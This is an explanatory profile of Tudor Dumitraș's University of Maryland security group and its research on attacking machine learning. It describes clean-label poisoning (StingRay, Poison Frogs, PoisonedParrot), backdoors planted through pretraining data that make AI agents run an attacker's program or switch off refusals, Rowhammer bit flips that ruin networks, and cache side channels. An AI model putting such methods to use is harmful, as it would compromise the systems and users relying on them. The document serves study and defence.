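# Tudor Dumitraș's Maryland lab: its students, its attacks on machine learning and its influence

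## The group, its members and the problem it works on

Tudor Dumitraș is a computer security researcher at the University of Maryland, College Park. He works with his doctoral students and outside collaborators to study how cyber attackers behave and how machine learning systems fail under deliberate attack. The group has found ways to corrupt the data from which a system learns, to ruin a neural network by flipping a single bit in a computer's memory, and to slow down networks designed for speed. Dumitraș says he aims to build defences on evidence about real attackers. The group's machine learning research repeatedly examines what someone outside the organisation that runs a system could know about it and do to it.

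Dumitraș earned his first degrees in Bucharest and Paris and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. He then spent two and a half years at the antivirus company Symantec's research arm, Symantec Research Labs, before joining Maryland in 2013. The University of Maryland announced in *Babadi, Dachman-Soled and Dumitras Receive Academic Promotions* (2026) that he would become a full professor on 1 July 2026, and his department's directory entry, *Dumitraș, Tudor*, gives him that title. He holds a joint appointment in the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies and is a core member of the Maryland Cybersecurity Center.

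### Measuring real attacks

Dumitraș's years at Symantec explain much of his later work. Academic security researchers at the time had trouble getting realistic data. In *Toward a Standard Benchmark for Computer Security Research*, Dumitraș and Shou explained that a useful collection can't simply be put on the web, because it has to contain working malicious code and information about its victims. Some researchers had avoided the privacy problem by generating artificial data with the same statistical profile as real samples. In *Benchmarking Computer Security Using WINE*, Dumitraș, Shou and Leita listed this as a weakness of existing benchmarks, since the threats change so often.

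Dumitraș's answer was the Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment, or WINE, a platform through which outside researchers could run experiments on data that Symantec already collected from its customers. The data came from ordinary computers in daily use, rather than from honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attackers), and included some 50 million antivirus reports. WINE also archived the data behind each experiment so that others could repeat it. In a position paper, Dumitraș and Efstathopoulos argued that researchers could determine which security products make people safer only by using field data of this kind.

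The best-known result from WINE concerns zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before anyone has publicly disclosed it. While the flaw is unknown, the software's maker cannot patch it and antivirus products have no signature (a pattern for recognising a known threat) to match. Such attacks are also very hard to study, because the evidence usually turns up only after somebody discovers them. Earlier researchers had compared the dates of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in public archives with the dates of disclosure, but many archived exploits are demonstrations that no criminal ever used. Dumitraș told the trade magazine eWEEK that he and his colleague Leyla Bilge wanted to look instead at "the exploits that are actively used in attacks in the real world".

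Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for zero-day attacks by working backwards from flaws that already had an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They used Symantec's public threat pages to find which viruses and worms exploited each flaw. From the antivirus reports in WINE, they then took the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, of every file that Symantec's products had detected as one of those threats. They searched a second data set, a log of programs downloaded by users who had opted in, for the earliest appearance of a file with the same hash. If the file appeared before the flaw was publicly disclosed, they counted the case as a zero-day attack, and the gap between the two dates estimates how long the attack ran unnoticed. The method works because the download log covers every program, including those that nobody yet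 suspects.

Bilge and Dumitraș studied data collected from 11 million machines between 2008 and 2011 and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously known of zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months and averaged 312 days. Most hit only a few machines, which suggests that attackers had picked their targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks on each vulnerability grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

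These durations are more likely too short than too long. Dumitraș pointed out in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* that they are measured from the first exploit recorded in WINE, and the real attack may have begun earlier. The count of 18 leaves out attacks that nobody ever caught, because a file could enter it only if Symantec eventually wrote a signature for it and tied it to a catalogued flaw. Eighteen is also a small number of cases to average. Still, Bilge and Dumitraș had replaced guesses about attackers with a measurement, and they argued that researchers should also test defences on field data instead of anecdotes.

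### A malware detector and its attackers

When Dumitraș and his students turned to machine learning, they found a field with many attacks but few measurements of attackers. Malware detection is the obvious example to use here, since the group has worked on it and it clearly has real attackers.

A company that runs an app store may want to catch malicious apps automatically. It gathers many thousands of apps, and analysts give each one a *label*, malicious or benign. The company then describes each app by its *features*, which are properties a program can check, such as whether the app sends text messages, whether it reads the contact list and which servers it contacts. *Training* automatically adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels for as many of these apps as possible. The company hopes the trained model will also classify new apps correctly.

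Suppose the model is very simple and uses three features. Training gives a weight of 2 to sending text messages, 1 to reading contacts, and −2 to showing a calendar, because calendars turned up mostly in harmless apps. The model adds up the weights of whatever features an app has and flags any app that scores above 1. A criminal's app that reads contacts and sends expensive text messages scores 3, and the store blocks it. (A deep neural network has millions of weights in many layers and works out most of its features for itself from raw data, but the logic of what follows is the same.)

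The criminal can now add a useless calendar to the app, which lowers its score to 1 and gets it through. This is an *evasion attack*, in which the attacker changes an input so that an already trained model misjudges it, without changing the model itself. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

The criminal can also attack the training data. Suppose the company retrains its model every month on newly submitted apps. The criminal submits a few hundred harmless apps that legitimately send text messages and read contacts, and analysts correctly label them benign. At the next training run the weights for those two features fall to, say, 0.6 and 0.3, and the original malicious app, unchanged, scores 0.9 and passes. This is a *poisoning attack*, which adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It moves the line between malicious and benign, whereas an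 evasion attack changes the app to get it across that line. A poisoning attack this crude would also let through a lot of other malware, and somebody would notice. A careful attacker therefore tries to shift the line only near one chosen app, so that the detector still works normally for everything else.

Both attacks were easy because the criminal in the example could see from the model's weights that a calendar is worth −2. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model under attack is a *white-box attacker*. An ordinary criminal would have to guess, usually by collecting some public apps, training a substitute detector on them, and finding a change that fools the substitute, in the hope that it also fools the real detector. *Transferability* is how well changes that fool the substitute work on the real detector. A change may fail to transfer if, for example, the store checks features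 the criminal hasn't thought of, uses a different learning algorithm, or trained its detector on quite different apps. The criminal also can't change some features, such as the sending of text messages in an app that makes its money that way.

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, resources and ability to make changes. The group later organized the main assumptions into its own scheme, the FAIL model, which describes an attacker by the features, algorithm and training instances the attacker knows, and by leverage, the share of the features the attacker can change.

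White-box attackers are still worth studying, because secrets leak, employees change jobs, and a defence that holds against someone who knows everything should hold against someone who knows less. But an attack's success with full knowledge does not show whether it would succeed using a substitute model trained on the wrong apps, which a company needs to know when deciding what to spend on defence. Dumitraș's group has mostly worked on this problem. The group calls an attacker realistic if their knowledge, access and budget are limited as they would be against a deployed system.

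Real attackers also have options that simplified mathematical models leave out, so their limitations do not always make them weaker. Much of the work of Dumitraș's doctoral students is finding these options.

### The doctoral students and their collaborators

Octavian Suciu came to attacks on machine learning through an older question, which software flaws matter. The US National Vulnerability Database recorded about 4,600 new flaws in 2010 and 18,300 in 2020, and attackers exploit only a few of them. In *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments*, Suciu (2021) trained prediction systems on social media posts, technical write-ups, sample code and other public traces to see whether these could show which flaws attackers were exploiting or soon would. Attackers can post on social media too, so they can write part of the training data themselves. The last part of the dissertation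 therefore covers such poisoning and describes which attackers could realistically attempt it.

Suciu defended the dissertation in October 2021 under Dumitraș's supervision. His committee included Thomas Goldstein, a Maryland machine learning researcher with whom he had also worked on poisoning. Suciu has reportedly moved to Google. A publication list on Google Research's page *Mihai Christodorescu* includes an Octavian Suciu among the roughly fifty co-authors of a 2026 paper on the privacy and security of AI agents. This fits the reports, but many of the co-authors are university researchers, so it does not confirm the move.

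Sanghyun Hong, who defended three months before Suciu, studied the security of the systems that run neural networks. In *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective*, Hong (2021) objected that most earlier researchers had treated a neural network as an isolated piece of mathematics. In use, a network runs on physical hardware, often in a data centre where strangers rent space on the same computer. Hong found that the way neural networks compute exposes them to three kinds of attack that hardware and systems specialists already knew well. An attacker can damage a network through Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Attackers can also reconstruct a network's secret design from the traces its computation leaves in the processor's cache, or alter inputs so that an energy-saving network does far more work than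 it should.

All of this work involved people outside the lab. Hong credits his knowledge of Rowhammer to Cristiano Giuffrida and Pietro Frigo, whom *Practical Hardware Attacks on Deep Learning* lists as project members from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Dana Dachman-Soled, a Maryland cryptographer, worked with Hong on the cache attack. He also spent three months at Google Brain under Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks against machine learning, who later sat on his dissertation committee. Hong went straight from Maryland to Oregon State University, where he is still an assistant professor, according to the university's profile *Sanghyun Hong*. He directs its Secure-AI Systems Laboratory, according to the university's *Advancing hardware-software codesign for AI-enabled systems*.

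Yigitcan Kaya finished later than the other two and put the group's complaint about threat models most directly. In the conventional scenario, an attacker slightly alters a picture of a dog so that the model calls it a cat. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, Kaya considered what this scenario leaves out. Attackers may want to slow the model down rather than make it give a wrong answer, as in a denial-of-service attack on a website. They may also produce inputs that are statistically so close to normal ones that tools meant to spot tampering miss them. Sometimes attackers don't need to tamper with anything, because the model already performs badly in real use. Security companies often train malware detectors on how programs behave in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and Kaya found that such detectors do badly on how programs behave on real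 machines.

After his doctorate, Kaya became a postdoctoral fellow in the SecLab, a security group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led by Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel. His project there was on machine learning defences that keep updating themselves as malware changes, according to *Meet Yigitcan Kaya*, a profile by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE), which manages the fellowship programme.

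The dissertations overlap, so not every result belongs to a single student. The attack that slows down energy-saving networks, for example, is in both Hong's dissertation and Kaya's. Hong recalls meeting Kaya at least once a week for four years, for more than four hours at a time, to argue over papers. He also writes that Dumitraș made a point of letting students choose their own research areas, which may be why one small group worked on social media posts, memory chips and malware.

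Michael-Andrei Panaitescu-Liess worked with the group but was not Dumitraș's doctoral student. In the notice for his defence in May 2026, he names Furong Huang, another Maryland professor, as his adviser. He co-wrote a 2021 paper with Hong, Kaya and Dumitraș, according to Hong's publication list, and Hong's dissertation thanks a "Michi Panaitescu", very probably the same person, among the research interns Hong mentored. In *Understanding and Connecting Fairness, Copyright, and Watermarking Through a Security Lens*, Panaitescu-Liess (2026) studied how a fix for one problem in machine learning can affect another. Methods that make a model fairer to minority groups can make it vulnerable to attack, and watermarks, hidden marks that identify text as machine-written, can make it harder to detect that a model was trained on copyrighted work. He shared Suciu, Hong and Kaya's concern with attackers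 who adapt, though by then he was working in Huang's group.

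## Poisoning attacks by people with limited knowledge and control

By 2018 researchers had published many attacks on machine learning, but their assumptions about the attacker varied widely and often went unstated. One "black-box" attacker, who supposedly couldn't see inside the model, might still know every feature it used, while another had only the raw data. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean, Kaya, Dumitraș and colleagues (2018) argued that nobody could judge the real danger of these attacks without a common way to describe attackers. They proposed the FAIL model for this purpose and used it to test StingRay, their own poisoning attack.

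### The FAIL model

A classifier receives each example as a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Its owner runs a learning algorithm A on a clean training set S*. In this notation, the model's four dimensions are:

- Features: the set R = {xᵢ : xᵢ is readable}, meaning the features that the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: A′, the learning algorithm with which the attacker trains a substitute model. It may differ from A.
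- Instances: S′, the labelled examples that the attacker has. These may be all of S*, part of it, or a separate collection.
- Leverage: the set W = {xᵢ : xᵢ is writable}, meaning the features that the attacker can change.

The features an attacker can read and the features they can change can differ a lot. Someone who wants to mislead a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit can read a flaw's official severity score in a public database, but can't change it. Most earlier tests of transferability had varied only the learning algorithm. But security companies keep their features secret more often than their algorithms, so Suciu and colleagues wanted to measure transferability along all four dimensions.

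They wrote a list of questions for anyone designing such a test. Which features could the owner keep secret? Does the attacker know the type of algorithm, or its exact settings? Are the attacker's examples good enough to train a decent substitute? Which features can the attacker change, and what else changes as a result?

They also used the model to audit published work. For each dimension, they asked whether an attack's threat model states the attacker's limits, and whether the researchers tested the attack under those limits. For five of the nine attacks, the researchers did not specify leverage and assumed that the attacker could change everything. For each defence, they asked whether it hides something from the attacker on that dimension, and whether it makes the attack harder on that dimension. A defence called feature squeezing, for example, simplifies the inputs in a way the attacker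 doesn't know, so it relies on secrecy about features.

### StingRay

StingRay is a clean-label poisoning attack aimed at one chosen example, the target. The attacker can insert training examples, but somebody else labels them, so the attacker can't, for example, submit a malicious app marked "benign".

To make each poison, the attacker starts from a base example that resembles the target and already has the label they want the target to get. They copy a few of the target's features into it, few enough that whoever labels it should still give it the same label. They then test the poison on their own substitute model and discard it if it noticeably harms the model's predictions. Each remaining poison does very little by itself, but different poisons copy different features, and together they teach the model to associate the target's features with the wrong label. The attacker keeps adding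 poisons until the substitute misclassifies the target or the budget runs out.

A last check measures the damage to everything else. The *performance drop ratio* is

PDR = performance(h) / performance(h*),

where h* is the model trained on clean data and h is the model trained on poisoned data. A ratio of 1 means no collateral damage. If the ratio falls below a set limit, the attacker gives up.

The group tested this at a realistic scale on Drebin, a published Android malware detector. Drebin learned from a collection of 123,453 apps described by 545,333 possible features, such as permissions and web addresses. Like the simple detector in the previous section, it gives each feature a weight. Suciu and colleagues chose malicious apps that Drebin would catch as targets, and built poisons by adding ten of a target's features to harmless apps. They allowed at most 425 poisons per attack, or 0.5%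 of the training data.

To test whether the poisons would really be labelled benign, the group built thousands of altered apps and sent them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines and that Drebin's creators had used for their labels. For this test, the group changed only features taken from an app's manifest, the file in which it declares its permissions and components. Manifest features make up about 40% of all the features. Some of the original apps had since been labelled malicious, so the useful comparison covers the 11,847 altered apps whose originals still counted as benign. VirusTotal labelled 10,536 of these (89%) benign. This is good evidence for the part of the attack that might seem least plausible, since real antivirus products did the labelling.

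An attacker with full knowledge succeeded against Drebin in 50% of cases, using 77 poisons on average. The performance drop ratio was 0.99, so a detector that scored 94% before the attack would still score about 93%. The success rate was 70% against an image classifier, 6% against a system that predicts exploits from Twitter posts and public databases, and 34% against one that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach.

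Leverage explains much of this spread. An attacker can post as many tweets as they like about a flaw, but most of the flaw's other features come from databases they don't control. The 34% for breach prediction is the average of a 63% success rate when the attacker could influence many features and a 5% rate when they could influence few.

Existing defences did badly against StingRay. One of them, RONI, removes a training example if it makes the model perform worse. StingRay's poisons do almost no harm one at a time, and RONI corrected none of the malware attacks the group could test it on. The group also wrote a stronger version that checks specifically for damage to the target. It corrected 15% of the attacks, even though it must be given the app the attacker is trying to protect in advance.

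### What happens when the attacker knows less

Suciu and colleagues then restricted the attacker's knowledge and control. For Drebin, they measured how often the attack worked on the attacker's substitute detector and how often those apparent successes carried over to the real one. They turned off StingRay's check on individual poisons for these tests.

| The attacker's limitation | Success on the substitute | Success on the real detector |
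|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Has a tenth of the training apps | 69% | 27% |
| Has 43,865 similar apps, none from the training set | 36% | 29% |
| Can change only manifest features | 32% | 32% |

Hiding the features from the attacker was by far the best protection; hiding the algorithm helped much less. Hiding the features also misled the attacker, who would have expected to succeed more than three-quarters of the time.

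The group found the same pattern for evasion. A well-known attack on a classifier of handwritten digits worked 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. When the attacker couldn't see a band of pixels around the edge of each image, success fell to 3% in one version of the test and 7% in another. Earlier researchers had reported that this attack transferred well, with success above 80%. Suciu and colleagues think it did so because the earlier researchers' method of generating training data made the attacker's substitute model unusually similar to the real one.

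Poisoning the image classifier was much harder to prevent. It still worked 63% to 71% of the time when pixels were hidden from the attacker. It worked slightly better, at 78%, when the attacker could change only three-quarters of the image. Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes made the poisons less conspicuous. That may be right, but chance may also have contributed. Each figure comes from 100 attacks, and when the attacker knew everything, randomness in the training software alone produced an eight-point gap between the substitute and the real model.

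These experiments can't show how well the attack would work against a company's live product. The group rebuilt the systems that weren't public, used small neural networks (the image classifier was right only 78% of the time), and simulated attackers that followed a fixed procedure. A real attacker might probe a detector for months to discover its secret features, but would also usually face several restrictions at once, whereas most of the tests imposed one at a time.

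### Poison Frogs and a possible defence

Suciu and Dumitraș also worked with Tom Goldstein's group on a second clean-label attack, described in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, they criticised Suciu and Dumitraș's own StingRay because its image attack needs poisons to fill at least 12.5% of every batch of examples that the network processes during retraining, which they thought might be unrealistic.

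Their method exploits the gap between how an image looks and how a network represents it internally. Let f(x) be the network's representation of image x just before its final decision. The attacker takes a target image t, say an airplane, and a base image b, say a frog, and computes the poison

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term moves the poison closer to the airplane in the network's internal representation. The second keeps it looking like the frog, and β sets the balance between the two. A person correctly labels the image "frog". When the network learns to classify it as a frog, it may also start to classify the nearby airplane as one.

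This worked very well in transfer learning, where a developer retrains only the last layer of a network that somebody else has trained. When the task was to tell dogs from fish, a single poisoned image succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. But this task was easy to attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say they would not expect a 100% success rate in general.

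When the developer retrains every layer, one poison isn't enough, because the network adjusts its early layers and learns to tell the poison from the target. The attackers therefore used about 50 poisons and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This made the network label a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the targets were airplanes, the attack succeeded 53% of the time for random targets and 70% for unusual ones. The attacker in these tests doesn't know the training data but knows the network and all its weights, which is plausible when a developer builds on a public network but much less plausible otherwise.

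Later researchers relaxed these conditions. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) made poisons that work on image classifiers unknown to the attacker. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch, whereas StingRay's image attack and Poison Frogs had both relied on retraining an existing network.

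Dumitraș's group also looked for a defence that didn't depend on the details of any one attack. During training, each example produces a *gradient*, which determines how far and in which direction to change the model's weights. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that poisons tend to produce gradients that are larger than those of clean examples and point in different directions. They proposed *gradient shaping*, which reduces these differences before they affect the model. They tested it with a privacy technique that caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise.

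Capping cut the success rate of a single Poison Frogs-type poison from 46.58% to 9.33% on a set of shopping records, with a modest loss of accuracy. On small colour photographs, it cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. Adding noise reduced that loss to 15% with about the same protection.

An attacker can get around the cap by using more poisons. On the shopping records, attacks with several poisons still succeeded more than 94% of the time under capping alone, and the average number needed rose only from about one to about five. Adding enough noise to cut the success rate to 7% also removed three-quarters of the model's accuracy. Gradient shaping also failed against a strong attack meant to ruin a model's overall accuracy, though Hong and colleagues considered that attack's poisons unrealistic.

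### Poisons that look like minorities

Gradient shaping leaves every example in the training set. Many other defences remove examples that look suspicious, often because they are hard for the model to learn. But rare, legitimate examples are also hard to learn, and methods for making models fairer use this fact to find members of minority groups and give them more weight. In *Like Oil and Water* (2025), Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, including Kaya and Dumitraș, tested what happens when a training set contains both minority examples and poisons.

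One of the fairness methods they tested trains a first model, then repeats the examples that model got wrong when training a second. Another groups examples by the model's internal representations of them and gives more weight to the smallest groups. In experiments with photographs of birds and faces, the two methods flagged between 98.2% and 100% of the poisons as minority examples, a higher share than they flagged of the rarest real group.

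A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. On the face photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were the rarest group, a backdoor attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the fairness method from amplifying any poisons. The effect was smaller on the bird photographs, where a similar attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to about 20%.

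They then tested a defence called EPIc, which removes isolated examples. It stopped most of the attacks, but it discarded legitimate minority examples at about the same rate as poisons. Compared with a version that spared the minority examples, it lowered accuracy on the worst-served group by 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points. On the face photographs, accuracy for that group was 40.5% instead of 54.8%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%.

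Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no cut-off based on how badly the model fits an example can separate minorities from poisons. Suppose the model gives the correct label of a minority example an average probability μ_c, and gives the false label of a poison a lower average probability μ_p. Suppose also that both probabilities vary independently with the same standard deviation σ. If

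σ ≤ √(1/√(1−ε) − 1) · (μ_c − μ_p)/2,

then a poison will look harder to learn than a minority example with probability above 1 − ε. A method that amplifies the hardest examples will therefore reach the poisons first. The condition is fairly strict. For 90% certainty and a gap of 0.5 between the averages, σ can't exceed about 0.06. The proof also covers only poisons made by giving a false label to examples from the group the model knows best, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

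Those experiments used standard image collections and an attacker who knew which groups were easiest to learn. They tested only defences that treat poisons as hard to learn. A defence that compares the training data with a small, trusted and well-balanced sample might avoid the problem, but such a sample is hard to collect.

### Copyrighted text in language models

*PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025), which Kaya co-wrote but Dumitraș did not, applied clean-label poisoning to language models. In its scenario, the attacker is a dishonest copyright holder who wants to sue an AI company for training on a text that the company never used. The company would filter out copies of the text, so the attacker takes overlapping fragments of a few words each and has an ordinary language model write a new, innocent-looking paragraph around each one. No single paragraph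 looks much like the original, but because the fragments overlap, a model trained on enough of them can piece the text together.

The researchers mainly tested this by fine-tuning Llama-7B, which means training an already trained language model further on a smaller collection. They used about 40,000 32-word passages from books published after the model's release, with poison making up 2% of the data. They then gave the model the first quarter of the target passage and measured how closely its continuations matched the rest. The match was about as close as if the model had trained on 30 to 40 exact copies of the passage.

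The attack also produced false results in the statistical tests that researchers and copyright holders use to judge whether a model trained on a given text. On a clean model, one such test could identify 84.1% of the real training passages without wrongly flagging the target. After poisoning with seven-word fragments, it could identify only 1.6% of them without flagging the target, because the target looked more like training data than almost all the real passages did.

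The attack defeated two existing defences, a filter for unnatural text and a training method designed to prevent memorisation. The researchers' own defence, ParrotTrap, looks for short word sequences that recur across many passages. It removed over 85% of the poisons made with longer fragments, but also up to 20% of the clean data, and it did worse with shorter fragments. An attacker who paraphrased the fragments might evade it. Every passage in the study had 32 words, so the results provide little evidence about long texts. An attacker would also need considerable access to supply 2% of a company's fine-tuning data.

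### Where language-model poisoning stands

Most companies choose their fine-tuning data with some care. They have much less control over the data for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of public web text. Anyone can put a page on the web, but researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which becomes impractical as models grow. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) still recorded the poison in each attack as a percentage.

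Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, and tried to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Under the older assumption that an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, the attack would have required about 600 times as much poisoned text.

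Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive *post-training*, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made a backdoor work more than 90% of the time, but a later round of clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated it.

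Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a backdoor that survives post-training. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text, and knows nothing about the model's design, its other training data or its post-training. The attacker wants an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, to run the attacker's program when a trigger appears. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a collection of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then put the models through three stages of clean post-training.

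The largest model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The models performed normally on ordinary tasks, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% for one with 4 billion. This trend is worrying, though it may not continue unchanged in leading commercial models, which are much larger.

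The two 2026 results may differ because the clean training taught different things. Training a model to refuse harmful requests directly counters a backdoor that switches refusals off. Hu and colleagues' poisons instead contained a false claim about what to do in a certain situation, which training in computer use may never correct.

The attack still worked to some extent when poisons made up only 0.0005% of the data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Both teams assumed that the documents would get past a company's filters, and getting past them is probably now the attacker's main obstacle. Keeping features secret, which protected Drebin, offers little help here because a language model's features are the words it reads, and everyone can see those.

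*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes another defense, which is to rewrite training data before a model learns from it. Rewriting should break up the exact fragments PoisonedParrot depends on. It may do less against Hu and colleagues' poisons, because a faithful rewrite would preserve their false statements.

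## Attacks through hardware and through methods that save computation

Poisoning and evasion attacks both work through data. An attacker who can alter a trained model's parameters in a computer's memory doesn't need to control any input features. Attackers can also do damage by making a model run longer, which raises the cost of running it even if its answers stay correct. Hong, Kaya and Dumitraș worked on both kinds of attack from about 2018.

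### One flipped bit

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) looked for the single change that would most harm a neural network. Engineers had good reason to think that networks tolerate damage, because they often delete or round off many of a network's weights and accuracy barely falls. Earlier researchers had corrupted 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters at random and lost no more than 5% of its accuracy.

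The harm depends on how computers write numbers. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The number 0.15625 equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, and a computer stores it as

0 01111100 01000000000000000000000

The middle group is 124 in binary. The computer subtracts a fixed 127 from it to get the exponent, −3. Flipping the last bit on the right changes the number by about 0.000000015, and flipping the first bit of the fraction raises it only to 0.21875. But flipping the first bit of the middle group turns 124 into 252, which makes the exponent 125 and the number 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10³⁷. A weight this large has far more effect than everything else the network computes.

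Almost all the weights in a trained network are smaller than 2, so this bit is nearly always 0 and the attacker has to flip it to 1. In the five models for which the team counted flips by direction, no flip from 1 to 0 did serious damage. Most networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero, so a hugely negative weight usually has no effect. This leaves about half the weights as useful targets. When the team replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative results through, the share of vulnerable weights in one network rose from 50% to 99%.

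Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers with six basic designs, on tasks ranging from handwritten digits to the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits made the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. They flipped every bit in the eight smallest models. Doing the same for the largest would have taken 942 days, so for the ImageNet models they sampled 20,000 parameters and flipped only the first exponent bit. In every model except the network without ReLU, 40% to 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Most models had at least one parameter in which a single flip removed over 90% of the model's accuracy.

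The team then considered an attacker who rents space on the same cloud server as the victim and uses Rowhammer to flip bits in memory. An attacker who can choose where a flip lands would nearly always succeed. The team simulated a blind attacker, who knows nothing about the model and can't steer the flips. They tested this attack on one ImageNet model, using published records of the flips that Rowhammer causes in 12 memory chips. They ran it 25 times per chip, with at most 300 rounds of hammering per run.

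The blind attacker did serious damage in an average of 15.6 of the 25 runs on each chip. The attack worked 24 times on the most vulnerable chip but only once on another, where a single flip removed 99.9% of the model's accuracy. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program, because the model's parameters filled most of its memory and few flips landed on anything else. A crash would have alerted the operator, whereas a ruined model keeps producing output. However, the simulation confined the flips to the victim program's memory, and a truly blind attacker might crash the whole machine.

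Secrecy helps less here than it did for the Drebin malware detector. Developers often build on a public network and leave its early layers unchanged. Every vulnerable parameter the team found in those layers was still vulnerable in the finished model, so an attacker could download the public network to find which parameters to target.

Limiting how large a network's intermediate results can get is a defence that takes fairly little computation. In one ImageNet model, a limit based on the largest values seen in normal use cut the share of vulnerable parameters from 47% to 5% with no loss of accuracy, though in another model 12% stayed vulnerable. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent, cut the share from 49% to zero in a small digit classifier. Hong has since worked on training networks to be less sensitive to corrupted parameters.

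### Rowhammer reaches graphics processors

The 2019 experiments targeted a computer's main memory, but most models now run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They produced only eight bit flips across the four memory banks they attacked, but single flips cut the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers by 56% to 80%. Hong's team had tested the same five designs. The new tests used 16-bit weights, which also have an exponent.

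*GPUHammer* confirmed that one real bit flip can ruin a model on hardware people use. It gave less support to the idea of a blind attacker, because with so few flips available, the attacker would have to find a weak spot in the memory and then get the victim's weights placed on it. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error correction was off. Some cloud customers turn it off because it can slow the card and takes up memory.

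A year later, both restrictions looked much weaker. Rowhammer attackers also access decoy rows, to divert the memory's built-in protection from the target. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to hammer the rows next to the target much harder than the decoys. On four models of NVIDIA card, this caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*, and rates this high make the blind attacker plausible again.

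NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence. It repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two, but it can miss three. With error correction on, Lin and colleagues still caused an unrepairable error on the A6000 about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until someone reset it. They also showed that an ordinary user could take full control of the system. These cards all use GDDR6 memory. Data-centre cards such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 use a different type, so the results don't directly apply to them.

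Researchers, Hong among them, have also studied whether flipped bits can weaken the safety training of language models.

### Reading a network's design from the cache

Another user of the same server can also gather information without changing anything. Companies spend heavily on finding good network designs, often with automated searches, and keep the results secret. A stolen design saves a competitor that expense and lets an attacker build a better substitute model.

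Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, recovered neural network designs from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same machine share. The victim and the attacker use the same public library for neural networks. The attacker removes a piece of the library's code from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long it takes to load again. If it loads quickly, the victim has just used it. Repeating this for many functions reveals the order of the network's operations and roughly how long each took.

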